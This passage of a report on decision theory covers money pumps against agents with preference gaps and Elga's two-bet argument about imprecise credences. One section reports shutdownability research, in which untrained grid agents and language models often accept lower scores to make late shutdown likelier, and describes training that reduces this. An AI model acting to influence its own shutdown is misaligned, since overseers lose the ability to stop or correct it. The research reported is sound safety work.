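More generally, if the agent accepts the second trade with probability q, the fee must exceed d(1 − q)/q for the exploiter to profit on average. If q is 1/4, for example, the fee must be more than three times d. The probability that the agent accepts the first trade affects how much the exploiter gains or loses on average, but not whether it gains or loses.

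The exploiter must keep the fee small enough that the agent still has a gap between A− and B. In the two-criteria example, this limits the fee to 3⅓ points off A's first score. The exploiter does best with goods that the agent finds hard to compare but the exploiter values about equally. For example, a dealer who can sell apples and oranges at the same price risks nothing by swapping them.

### Repeating a refused offer

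Suppose the exploiter repeats each offer until the agent accepts it. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time refuses n offers in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. It therefore eventually accepts both trades with probability 1 and ends up with A−. The same is true for any fixed chance of acceptance above zero.

The exploiter always gets B back, so the cost d no longer affects the profit, but the cost of making offers does. With a fair coin, the two trades take four offers on average, so if each offer costs c, the expected profit is f − 4c.

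The next table shows what happens if the exploiter can make only a limited number of offers. It assumes the exploiter never uses its last offer to propose B for A, because it could not then collect the fee.

| Maximum number of offers | Agent keeps A | Agent ends up with B | Agent ends up with A− | Fee must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | d |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | d/2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3/16 | 11/16 | 3d/11 |
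| 5 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 13/16 | 2d/13 |

The exploiter can continue after the agent's first loss. In the two-criteria example, the agent has a gap between (10, 0) and (0, 7), and another between (0, 7) and (5, 0), so two trades can halve what it holds. The same pattern repeats with (5, 0), (0, 3.5) and (2.5, 0), and so on at every scale. An agent that tosses a new coin for every offer can lose almost everything this way, even though it never accepts anything it prefers less than what it currently holds.

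An agent with memory can prevent this, but how well depends on what it remembers. If it tosses one coin for each trade and gives the same answer whenever the exploiter repeats the offer, its chance of ending up with A− is again 1/4. It could also keep count of the offers and become less likely to accept with each repetition. If it accepts the first offer with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on, its chance of ever accepting is only 1/2.

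The agent does better if it tosses a coin once to choose between the plan for A and the plan for B, and then keeps to the chosen plan unless it comes to prefer something else. It then ends up with A or B, each with probability 1/2, and never with A−, however often the exploiter repeats its offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this way of keeping to plans the Conservative Approach. He argues that rationality can't require it, because options the agent has lost no longer matter. But the agent is protected as long as it reliably keeps to its plans.

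Foresight can also help if the agent knows how many offers to expect. Suppose the exploiter will offer A− for B up to three times. Once the agent holds B, if it tosses a coin at each offer, it has a 7/8 chance of ending up with A−. Under the lottery rule, it must keep A if that chance is above 5/6, so it refuses to trade A for B. If the exploiter will offer A− at most twice, the chance is only 3/4, and the agent may still accept B.

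### Whether the exploiter's profit matters

In discussing his Three-Way Money Pump, Gustafsson considers the objection that it may seem odd for the irrationality of a choice to depend on how much someone else gains from it. In this pump, an agent with cyclic preferences always ends up paying for something it could have had for free. But the exploiter may have to give the agent a different item from the one it started with, and the agent may prefer the new item to the original even after paying. Gustafsson thinks this makes the agent look less irrational. In his view, giving an exploiter something for nothing is worrying in a different way from merely reaching a dominated outcome.

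However, his Principle of Unexploitability applies even if the exploiter makes no profit. The souring it forbids can be a payment, but it can also be a bruise on the apple that benefits nobody.

The coin-tossing agent can lose money even when the exploiter also loses money on average. This happens if the fee is less than d and the agent ends up with A−, because it has then paid for its own apple. If the exploiter can repeat its offers for free, its profit becomes certain, but the agent's preferences still don't require it to accept any trade, so the pump is still non-forcing.

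Repetition strengthens one criticism of the agent. When each offer comes only once, its defender can say that it didn't know it would end up with A−. But if it knows that the exploiter will repeat the offers without limit, and that it will keep tossing coins, it can foresee from the start that it will pay. Its behavior is then much closer to knowingly paying for what it could have kept, though the fault lies in how it chooses rather than in its preferences.

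### Training AI agents to choose at random

In AI research, random choice has served a different purpose. Thornley argued that agents meeting certain conditions will often try to influence when they shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists backward induction among his assumptions. Another is that the agents have complete preferences. He drops that assumption in his own proposal, which uses preference gaps between different shutdown times.

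In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a training method for this proposal on simple agents that collect coins in small grids. In their main example, an episode ends after four moves unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 without the extra moves and 3 with them. They wanted the agent to press the button half the time and collect the best available coin either way.

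The method groups episodes into series and lowers the reward for episode lengths that the agent has already chosen often in the series. With two possible lengths, the reward for a coin of value c in the i-th episode is

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/2) × c/m,

where N is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length in the series, and m is the most it could collect in an episode of that length. If it chose the long episode in the first two rounds, the multiplier in the third is 0.9 for another long episode and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose each length with probability 1/2.

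Thornley and colleagues trained agents for 2,048 series of 64 episodes each. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time, while agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time and collected the best coin for each length.

Thornley and colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing randomly. This definition also covers indifference, so they use comparisons between grids to argue for preferential gaps. Their agents reliably chose a long episode with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1, but chose randomly between either of these and a short episode with a coin worth 1. This is the pattern in the small-improvement test. However, they trained a separate agent for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

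In 2025 Thornley argued that a lack of preference between different lengths, together with some other conditions, implies that an agent never gives anything up to change its chances of shutting down at different times. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents to handle many situations and tested them on 200 grids they had not seen in training. They measured the randomness of the agents' choices by entropy, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. Agents trained with the new method scored about 0.75 and 0.77 with two training algorithms, and agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. A small language model trained with the method chose the long option 436 times and the short one 564 times in 1,000 prompts.

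A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trains two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both come very close to an even split on new tasks. It also tests whether the models would accept lower scores to make late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech and has a 60% chance of shutting down early, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, with a score of 9. It can change these chances to 30% and 70%, but its scores then fall to 3 and 8. The change raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, even though it lowers the score by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late.

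| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Share of prompts where paying is the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 and 0.30 | 0.59 and 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 and 0.23 | 0.53 and 0.00 |

These results support the proposal, but they also show why repetition matters. A model that always takes its likelier option would almost never pay, but one that samples its answer and pays with probability 0.3 on each of ten independent occasions would pay at least once with probability 0.97. As a side effect of the training, the Llama model tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every shutdown time.

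A model might also be more predictable than intended. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models sample poorly from simple distributions. For example, they heavily favor the letter C when asked to write multiple-choice questions. An exploiter could learn such a bias and plan its offers around it.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent can be exploited through a series of trades. The language models answer single prompts, and the grids contain no offers to swap one outcome for another and then swap that for a worse version of the first. By design, agents in training also can't observe or remember which lengths they chose before, so they get no practice using past choices to refuse a bad trade. A direct test would give a trained agent a long task with a score of 10, offer to swap it for a short task with a score of 7, and then offer to swap that for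 a long task with a score of 8, repeating each offer the agent refused.

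## Two favourable bets offered one after the other

Preference gaps can also come from an agent's beliefs. An agent that cares only about money can rank $10 above $5, but if it has no precise probability for rain, it may be unable to rank a bet on rain against keeping its money. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets that together guarantee a profit, and argues that no good account of choice with imprecise probabilities explains why rejecting both is irrational. He concludes that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities.

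### How imprecise beliefs create gaps

Elga begins with three kinds of evidence. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss should be close to 83%. Someone who knows almost nothing about whether an even number of people were born in 1984 should still give it a probability near 50%. But if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it is hard to see what probability anyone should give to the next object being toothpaste.

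Isaac Levi, James Joyce, Peter Walley and others think that such evidence calls for imprecise credences, which means that a set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs better than a single function does. In the toothpaste case, the set might include a function for each probability from 10% to 80%. They think that even an agent with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on one number given the same evidence.

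Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities is not a good substitute, as Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Suppose, for example, that someone knows only that a car takes between one and two minutes to cover a mile. Spreading belief evenly over the times gives a probability of 1/2 that it takes less than a minute and a half. But the car's speed is between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and it takes less than a minute and a half if its speed is above 40. Spreading belief evenly over the speeds therefore gives a probability of 2/3. A set of functions can include both answers, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them.

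An agent with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions and, as in Bewley's theory, prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, considers a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true. If the agent's probabilities for the claim range from 10% to 80%, it prefers buying the ticket at any price below 10 cents and prefers not buying it at any price above 80 cents. Between those prices, it has a preference gap.

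The small-improvement test shows that this is not indifference. At 45 cents, some functions favour buying and others favour not buying, and the same is true at 44 cents. An agent with a precise probability of 45% would be indifferent at 45 cents and would prefer to buy at 44.

### Elga's bets and his premise

Let H be some claim to which the agent gives a probability between 10% and 80%. A bookmaker offers two bets, the second immediately after the agent has accepted or rejected the first:

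- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming and that its opinion about H will not change between them. It values every dollar equally and cares about nothing else. If x is the probability of H, the expected values of the bets are

Bet A: −10x + 15(1 − x) = 15 − 25x

Bet B: 15x − 10(1 − x) = 25x − 10.

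As x rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the value of Bet A falls from 12.5 to −5 and the value of Bet B rises from −7.5 to 10. The agent therefore has a gap between taking either bet alone and taking neither.

| Bets accepted | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false | Expected value at x = 0.1 | Expected value at x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bet A only | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
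| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This case has the same form as the example with two criteria. The gains if H is true and if H is false replace the two scores, and the probability of H replaces the weight. The agent prefers accepting both bets to accepting neither, because it gets $5 more whether or not H is true. It has a gap between every other pair of rows.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one bet. It need not accept both, since an agent that is confident of H may prefer Bet B alone. An agent with a precise probability x for H always accepts at least one, because it accepts Bet A if x is below 0.6 and Bet B if x is above 0.4, and every x meets at least one of these conditions. The argument doesn't depend on the range of 10% to 80%, because Elga claims that one can find a similar pair of bets for any agent with an imprecise probability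 for something.

Chandler points out that the agent never gets to choose between accepting both bets and accepting neither. The first offer settles only Bet A, and if the agent rejects it, the remaining choice is between Bet B and nothing. The premise is therefore not a case of the familiar rule against choosing an option when a better one is available, although it may look like one.

Elga admits that he has no further argument for the premise. He asks readers to imagine an agent that cares only about money, knows in advance exactly what it will be offered and still rejects both bets, and to agree that it is not perfectly rational. Mahtani agrees and calls rejecting both stupid. Levi accepted that such an agent can be perfectly rational, because he thought that an agent need not use the same probability function in two different decisions.

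An agent that rejects both bets misses a sure gain but loses nothing, like one that stops at A in the sweetening tree. Gustafsson denies that missing a sure gain is always irrational, but his reason comes from infinite series of offers. Here there are only two offers, so the premise that missing a sure gain is irrational remains plausible.

### Permissive and strict rules

The most natural rules for imprecise credences are permissive, meaning that they let the agent accept or reject a bet whenever its probability functions disagree about it. Each of Elga's bets is then optional, so the agent may reject both. According to Elga, rules proposed by Levi, Walley, I. J. Good and Teddy Seidenfeld, among others, have this consequence. In a passage Elga quotes, Seidenfeld repeats a story that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would bet neither on an event nor against it at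 odds of 1:2, and replies that cowards may be rational.

A strict rule avoids the problem by fixing exactly how the agent should bet. Under the midpoint rule, for example, the agent evaluates every bet at the midpoint of their range, here 45%. Bet A is then worth $3.75 and Bet B is worth $1.25, so the agent accepts both.

Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having imprecise credences. Under the midpoint rule, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to the agent. If the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it also seems too thin to support a price of exactly $45.

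The midpoint rule has another problem, which Elga credits to Sarah Moss. He had written that agents who follow the rule bet as if they had precise probabilities, but she showed that this is not always true. For example, suppose an agent gives toothpaste a probability between 0 and 60%, and gives soap and "toothpaste or soap" the same range. It will pay up to $30 for a $100 ticket on toothpaste, $30 for one on soap, and only $30 for one that pays on either. An agent with precise probabilities that valued the first two tickets at $30 each would value the third at $60.

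Elga also considers and rejects three kinds of rule that tie the second choice to the first. He later acknowledged that he had not considered carefully enough what happens when an agent looks ahead.

### Comparing the lowest expected values

Γ-maximin compares options by their lowest expected values. A myopic chooser using this rule first compares Bet A with no bet. It rejects Bet A, because the bet's lowest expected value is −5 and the value of no bet is 0. It then compares Bet B with no bet and rejects Bet B too, because that bet's lowest expected value is −7.5. The rule requires both rejections rather than merely permitting them.

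A sophisticated chooser considers the second offer first. If it has accepted Bet A, it chooses between holding both bets and holding Bet A alone. If it has rejected Bet A, it chooses between Bet B and nothing.

| Response to Bet A | Lowest value if it accepts Bet B | Lowest value if it rejects Bet B | Predicted response to Bet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 5 | −5 | Accept |
| Reject | −7.5 | 0 | Reject |

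Bet B is too risky to take on its own, but it pays exactly when Bet A loses, so an agent that holds Bet A can use it as a hedge. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to both bets, worth 5, and rejecting it leads to neither, worth 0, so the agent accepts Bet A and then Bet B.

In a footnote to his 2010 paper, Elga claimed that the version of this rule defended by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin often allows an agent to reject both bets. He withdraws the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). There he goes through the same reasoning for an agent whose range runs from 0 to 1, assuming that the agent expects to follow the rule at its later choice. He credits Seidenfeld, who had pressed closely related points in correspondence, and Sahlin and Weirich, who defended the rule independently in *Unsharp sharpness*. He adds that Γ-maximin has surprising consequences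 in other cases, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid information.

Chandler proves that the result holds for every range, provided the agent trusts itself to choose rationally later, will remember its first choice and knows that its opinion about H won't change. Extending the calculation shows which bets the agent accepts. If the whole range is below 0.4, the agent accepts only Bet A, and if the whole range is above 0.6, it accepts only Bet B. If the range includes any probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent accepts both.

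The naive chooser also does well with Γ-maximin. Accepting both bets has the highest minimum value of the four plans, so the chooser accepts Bet A. At the second offer, both bets together still have a higher minimum value than Bet A alone, so it accepts the second bet as planned.

Mahtani doubts that agents with imprecise credences can make the predictions that sophisticated choice requires. In her view, when a bet's price is within their range, such agents typically accept or reject it on a whim, and might decide differently another time on the same evidence. An agent that has rejected Bet A and then accepts Bet B stakes $10 to get back $25 if H is true, which is like paying 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if H is true. Since 40 cents is well within the range, she expects the agent's response to be unpredictable. If the agent could predict its response here but not in everyday cases, that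 difference would need explaining.

Suppose the agent has no idea how it will respond to the second offer, and chooses the first response whose worst possible expected value is higher. The result then depends on the order of the bets. If Bet A comes first, the worst expected value is −5 for accepting and −7.5 for rejecting, so the agent accepts. If Bet B comes first, the worst is −7.5 for accepting and −5 for rejecting, so the agent rejects. It might then arbitrarily reject Bet A as well and end up with nothing.

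Γ-maximin also handles the two bets partly by making the agent's preferences complete. It ranks all options, and Seamus Bradley objects in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019) that this makes it too precise, since one reason to adopt imprecise credences was to allow incomplete preferences. If the agent's credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%, the rule requires the agent to pay up to $10 for the $100 ticket on H and to demand at least $80 for issuing one. These two prices are as exact as the midpoint rule's $45, though the difference between them still reflects how little the agent knows.

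### When either response to the second bet is permissible

Maximality leaves the agent's preferences incomplete, so a myopic agent may accept or reject each bet. If it decides each bet by tossing a fair coin, it has a 1/4 chance of rejecting both.

The naive chooser considers all four plans and rules out rejecting both bets, but it may still end up doing so. Suppose it plans to accept only Bet B, so it rejects Bet A. At the second offer it has a preferential gap between Bet B and nothing, so it may reject Bet B as well. If it picks one of its three acceptable plans at random and then tosses a coin at the second offer, it rejects both bets with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

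A sophisticated chooser can't narrow down its second response either. After accepting Bet A, it may add Bet B or keep Bet A alone, which has a higher expected value than both bets together if x is below 0.4. After rejecting Bet A, it may take Bet B or nothing. So at the first offer, it must compare two sets of outcomes. The some-continuation, every-continuation and dominance rules all allow it to reject Bet A.

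The lottery rule usually allows this too. Suppose the agent would accept Bet B with probability q whether or not it accepted Bet A. The second offer then adds q(25x − 10) to the expected value of both accepting and refusing Bet A. The expected value of accepting minus that of refusing is still 15 − 25x, so the agent still has a gap.

Looking ahead helps only if the agent's first response affects its second. Let d be how much more likely the agent is to accept Bet B after accepting Bet A than after rejecting it. Accepting Bet A is then better by

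15 − 25x + d(25x − 10).

At x = 0.1 this is 12.5 − 7.5d, which is always positive. At x = 0.8 it is −5 + 10d, which is positive only if d is above 1/2. So an agent that would accept Bet B with probability 0.9 after accepting Bet A, and with probability 0.3 after rejecting it, has d = 0.6 and must accept Bet A. An agent that always hedges, like the Γ-maximin chooser, has d = 1 and gains $5 for every x. But maximality gives an agent no reason to hedge, so an agent that follows maximality would have to know from some other source that it tends to hedge.

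Chandler shows that maximality permits rejecting both bets even if the agent trusts its later choices and remembers its earlier ones. He uses an extreme set of two functions, one certain of H and the other certain that H is false, and supposes that the agent is equally likely to accept or reject Bet B whatever it did before. According to the function that is certain of H, rejecting Bet A is worth 7.5 and accepting it is worth −2.5, so rejecting it is permissible. (Chandler names the other function here, but this does not affect the result.) Rejecting Bet B afterwards is also permissible, because rejecting it is better according to the function that is certain H is false.

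How serious this is depends on whether a permitted mistake counts against a choice rule. Bradley reports that he and Katie Steele suggested ruling out only *obligatory* sure losses. By that standard, myopic Γ-maximin fails because it requires the agent to reject both bets, while maximality, which only permits this, passes. Elga's premise is stricter, because it rules out even permitting the agent to reject both.

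### Accepting the first bet as a precaution

Gustafsson's rule, precautionary backward induction, forbids more than these other rules do. The application to Elga's bets below is this report's own. Accepting Bet A has two permissible outcomes and so does rejecting it, which gives four pairs to compare. The rule forbids rejecting Bet A if the agent prefers the outcome of accepting it in at least one pair and the outcome of rejecting it in none.

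| Outcome of accepting Bet A | Compared with Bet B only | Compared with neither bet |
|---|---|---|
| Both bets | Gap | Prefers both bets |
| Bet A only | Gap | Gap |

The agent has a preference in only one comparison, and that preference favours accepting Bet A, so the agent must accept it. The agent may then accept or reject Bet B. If the bookmaker offers Bet B first, the same comparisons apply with the bets exchanged, so the agent must accept Bet B and may then accept or reject Bet A. In either order, the agent accepts the first bet and so satisfies Elga's premise.

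| Chooser | With Γ-maximin | With maximality |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Rejects both | May reject both |
| Naive | Accepts both | May reject both |
| Sophisticated, with the lottery rule for open choices | Accepts both | May reject both unless d is above 1/2 |
| Sophisticated, with precaution for open choices | Accepts both | Must accept the first bet |
| Resolute | Accepts both | Accepts at least one |

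Elga wanted a rule that forbids rejecting both bets, leaves Bet B optional when the bookmaker offers it alone, and has a natural motivation. Precaution meets the first two conditions. It also doesn't require the agent to change its beliefs or to treat the second offer differently because of how it responded to the first.

Gustafsson's four premises offer a possible motivation if Elga's premise replaces the one about sourings. Suppose the agent's credences and preferences are rational and it rejects both bets. Elga's premise implies that this sequence is irrational, so decomposition implies that one of the rejections is irrational. Separability rules out the second, because Bet B on its own is optional. The first rejection is therefore irrational, and independence implies that this doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Elga could answer that the imprecise credences themselves are irrational.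 But he reaches that conclusion by eliminating the alternatives, and he does not discuss the possibility that rejecting the first bet is irrational whatever the agent does next.

This argument is needed because the narrower precaution rule doesn't cover Elga's case. That rule applies when the agent can take a single prospect immediately, as it could if the bookmaker offered $5 outright instead of Bet A. But accepting Bet A leads to a further choice. Without this argument, the verdict would therefore depend on the general rule, which can forbid every option in some trees.

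Michael St Jules made a similar argument in a comment on Grilo (2026), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Elga's paper. He recommended accepting Bet A to rule out rejecting both bets. He argued that accepting it might turn out better than rejecting it, and that the agent can ignore all other cases because the results in them are incomparable. Grilo objected that imprecise probabilities are supposed to make Bet A optional. St Jules replied that they make it optional when the agent faces it alone, but not when Bet B is coming.

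That reply is correct, but ignoring the incomparable cases is risky because it assumes that a gap can never count against an option. Thornley showed that a principle of this kind leads to cyclic preferences between lotteries, so St Jules's argument is safer as advice about this decision tree than as a general principle.

Another commenter, Evan LaForge, proposed treating the two offers as a single choice among four plans and discarding the plan to accept neither. He added that an agent that chose the plan to accept only Bet B would prefer Bet B to nothing, and so would accept it when offered. This is true of an agent with a precise probability, but an agent with imprecise credences may choose that plan without preferring Bet B to nothing.

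### The price of the precaution

Precaution can require an agent to accept a bet that has negative expected value on most of its probability functions. Suppose the agent's probability for H runs from 39% to 95%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from 5.25 down to −8.75, and that of Bet B from −0.25 up to 13.75. All the gaps in the earlier comparisons remain, so the agent must accept Bet A if the bookmaker offers it first. It may not decline Bet A and take only Bet B, even if it is certain that it would accept Bet B.

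If the bottom of the range rises from 39% to 41%, the agent is no longer required to accept Bet A. Every probability function in the range now favours Bet B over nothing, and both bets over Bet A alone, so the agent will accept Bet B whether or not it accepts Bet A. Its first choice is therefore between Bet B and a certain $5, and it has a preferential gap between them. It is odd that such a small change in belief removes the requirement, which held only because the old range left open a slight possibility that Bet B was unfavourable.

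Precaution also requires a safe first choice. Bradley traces Elga's problem to Peter Hammond, who raised a version of it against Levi in 1988. In Hammond's version, either first choice can be part of a sequence that no function in the set recommends. Elga's bets take this form if the agent must first take one of them and can then pay $1 to swap it for the other. With a range of 10% to 80%, the agent has a gap between keeping its bet and swapping. The case is then a Dual-Souring Money Pump, in which precaution forbids neither first choice.

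## Proposals for avoiding the rejection of both bets

Precaution applies only to the choice about Bet A, whereas Elga looked for a solution in the choice about Bet B. He considered three proposals for why an agent that has rejected Bet A can't also reject Bet B and remain perfectly rational: its beliefs have changed, it has made a plan, or it would complete an irrational sequence. He dismissed all three, but other writers have defended versions of them.

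### Narrowing the range of probabilities

Under the narrowing proposal, an agent that acts drops every probability function on which the act was a mistake. Suppose its probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%. Rejecting Bet A is a mistake if the probability is below 60%, so an agent that rejects it narrows its range to between 60% and 80%. Bet B is then worth at least $5 on every remaining function, and the agent accepts it. If the agent instead accepts Bet A, its range narrows to between 10% and 60%, and it may accept or reject Bet B.

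Elga objects that the agent would be changing its beliefs without new evidence. Suppose H is the claim that it will rain, and the agent may reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that isn't waterproof. If it puts on the poncho, it has to become confident of rain, and if it puts on the jacket, it has to become confident of dry weather. Yet it has learned only what it is wearing, which neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it.

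Mahtani adds a case in which the agent should be free to decide again. A bookmaker sells two tickets on the same claim for 50 and 51 cents, each worth $1 if the claim is true. The agent's probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80%, and it buys both tickets on a whim. Five minutes later, the bookmaker explains that the tickets have blown away, cancels the sales and repeats both offers. Mahtani thinks the agent might now turn both down. The narrowing proposal rules this out, because buying the 51-cent ticket left the agent with no probability below 51%.

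### Sally and the plan to accept Bet B

An agent could make a plan instead of changing its beliefs. When it rejects Bet A, it plans to accept Bet B, and it carries out the plan unless something unforeseen happens. It has to know that it will be offered Bet B, but it doesn't have to predict what it would do without a plan.

Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence that it will rain. In one situation, she rejects Bet A and a bookmaker then offers her Bet B. In another, Bet B is the only bet she ever gets. Each choice about Bet B affects her money in the same way in both situations. Her beliefs about rain are also the same, and she knows exactly what each choice leads to. Elga concludes that the same rational requirements must apply in both situations, because they are alike in every respect she cares about. The planning proposal conflicts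 with this conclusion, since it lets her reject Bet B only when it is the only bet she gets.

This is decision-tree separability applied to bets. Dynamic Strong Maximality and Thornley's rule face the same objection, because both let options the agent has turned down limit its later choices.

One might propose that Sally may not reject both bets if doing so would break her plan. Elga replies that if breaking it would make her feel guilty, she cares about something besides money, which the example rules out. If she doesn't mind breaking it, he finds it mysterious why the plan should matter. A bare requirement not to break plans seems to him no more plausible than one not to break mirrors.

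Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that agents who keep their plans do better at satisfying their desires. Elga prefers an objection by Michael Bratman, which adapts the complaint that rule utilitarians worship rules. This complaint is strongest when following a rule means doing something worse. But Sally can keep her plan without acting against her desires, because she has no preference between Bet B and nothing.

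Mahtani points out that, on Bratman's later (2012) view, an agent that still assesses the reasons for its intention in the same way should normally keep the intention. This gives Sally some reason to accept Bet B, but it doesn't remove Elga's puzzle. If reconsidering has no downside for her and she doesn't like the result any less, a defender of this view still has to explain what she does wrong.

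### Judging the two rejections together

Perhaps each rejection is rational and only rejecting both bets is irrational. Elga adapts this proposal from Caspar Hare and from Brian Weatherson, whose rule also inspired Thornley's.

The proposal permits the act of rejecting Bet B in both situations, but it also requires a perfectly rational agent to avoid irrational sequences. So Sally can reject Bet B and remain perfectly rational only if she hasn't already rejected Bet A. Elga counts this as a difference in what rationality requires of her.

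A defender can reply that a criticism of two choices depends on both. Someone who takes a train to a city and the next train straight back has wasted a journey, while someone who takes only the second train has not, even though both take the same second train. According to Mahtani, Jonathan Weisberg suggests that Elga slips between treating the responses to the two bets as one act and treating them as two. But if the criticism applies only to the pair, it doesn't help Sally decide about Bet B. This is Gustafsson's complaint about irrational sequences that contain no irrational step.

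Susanna Rinard's version handles this better. As Bradley explains, she treats an act as determinately permissible only if every function in the agent's set permits it, and as determinately impermissible if none does. No probability function supports rejecting both bets, so an agent that rejects both has certainly made a mistake, although it may be indeterminate which rejection was wrong. The same is true of an agent with complete but indeterminate preferences that takes both steps in the souring tree.

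Rinard holds that in both situations it is indeterminate whether Sally may reject Bet B, so the earlier offer makes no difference. The drawback is that Bet B is no longer clearly optional when it is offered alone, whereas Elga wanted a rule that definitely permits Sally either to accept or to reject it in that case.

Rohan Sud places the requirement on the first bet, much as precaution does. In Bradley's summary, Sud's agent avoids any option that could begin a sequence that no function in its set ranks highest. Rejecting Bet A could begin such a sequence and accepting it couldn't, so the agent must accept Bet A. To apply the rule, the agent needs to know what it might do later but doesn't have to predict what it will do. Sally may reject Bet B in both situations, and if she makes a mistake, it is rejecting Bet A. Like precaution, though, Sud's rule doesn't help in Hammond's version of the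 problem, where neither first choice is safe.

### Allowing an agent to reject both

Levi and Seidenfeld do not accept that an agent must take at least one bet. Levi's rule is E-admissibility, with further conditions that depend on the agent's values. If the agent chose among all four combinations at once, this rule would forbid rejecting both bets, because no function ranks that combination highest. When the bets come one at a time, however, one function can support rejecting the first bet and a different function can support rejecting the second.

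Elga reports two reasons why Levi accepted that rational agents are free to reject both bets. Levi thought it overwhelmingly plausible that rational agents may have indeterminate probabilities, and he saw this freedom as an unavoidable consequence. He also thought that denying it would impose an "excessive rigidity" on an agent's judgements of probability over time.

Seidenfeld and his colleagues likewise distinguish sharply between a sequential problem and the corresponding single choice. They impose no general requirement that rules out rejecting both bets. But their theory's recommendations also depend on the rule an agent uses to protect itself against bad results, and some of these rules would lead the agent to accept at least one bet.

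On these views, an agent doesn't have to predict its response to Bet B, and Sally may reject Bet B in either situation. Levi and Seidenfeld can therefore agree with Elga about Sally and use her case to argue against him. If nothing is wrong with rejecting Bet B when it is offered alone, and her earlier choice doesn't matter, then nothing is wrong with rejecting it after Bet A. To preserve his premise, Elga has to fault either the first rejection or her credences, and he faults her credences.

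Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Mahtani notes that they also raise the possibility of looking ahead, but that their main objection rests on their lower standard for choice rules, which excludes only obligatory sure losses. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, reports their further argument that similar problems can arise for agents with precise credences if their values are imprecise or incommensurable. Bradley and Steele think such problems shouldn't make us give up imprecision in either credences or values.

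The comparison won't persuade Gustafsson, who argues against preference gaps in general, but it challenges anyone who accepts Elga's argument and also thinks it reasonable to have no preference between a career in law and one in music.

Bradley defends the lower standard by comparing what agents can achieve with different amounts of information. An agent that knows the true state of the world can get the best actual result. One that knows only the objective chances can get the best expected result given those chances, and one that has only precise credences can do what is best by its own estimate. He thinks the standard for success may change again when an agent's credences are imprecise. But this doesn't show that the standard should drop far enough to let the agent reject both bets, because the agent can see, without estimating how likely H is, that taking both bets pays $5 more than taking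 neither.

### Chandler's weaker principle

Chandler distinguishes two of Elga's claims and argues that Elga establishes neither. The first is that a rational agent never rejects both bets if it knows about them in advance and its beliefs about H don't change. The second is that precise credences account for this, while no promising theory of imprecise credences does.

Chandler disputes the second claim, arguing that valuing each bet separately doesn't show which choices a rule permits. At a probability of 80%, Bet A alone is worth −5, but accepting it is worth 5 to an agent that will also accept Bet B. His proof that maximality lets an agent reject both bets also applies to E-admissibility and interval dominance, an even more permissive rule that forbids an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Γ-maximin doesn't let an agent reject both bets under the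 conditions on trust, memory and self-knowledge described earlier.

Chandler therefore suggests a weaker principle, which forbids rejecting both bets only when the agent meets those conditions. Elga gives no reason to prefer his stronger principle, so he has no case against Γ-maximin. Chandler doesn't defend the weaker principle either. A defence of it would count against maximality and E-admissibility but not against imprecise credences as such.

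Precise agents still have an advantage, because they satisfy even Elga's stronger principle, as an appendix to Chandler's paper proves. A precise agent can rationally reject Bet B only if x, its probability for H, is at most 0.4. By the earlier formula for looking ahead, accepting Bet A is then at least 5 better than rejecting it, however the agent expects its first response to affect its second. So the agent should have accepted Bet A.

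By contrast, a Γ-maximin agent that wrongly expects to reject Bet B whether or not it accepts Bet A will reject both bets, as a myopic agent does. Its mistake explains the bad result, but an agent with precise probabilities could make the same mistake without rejecting both bets.

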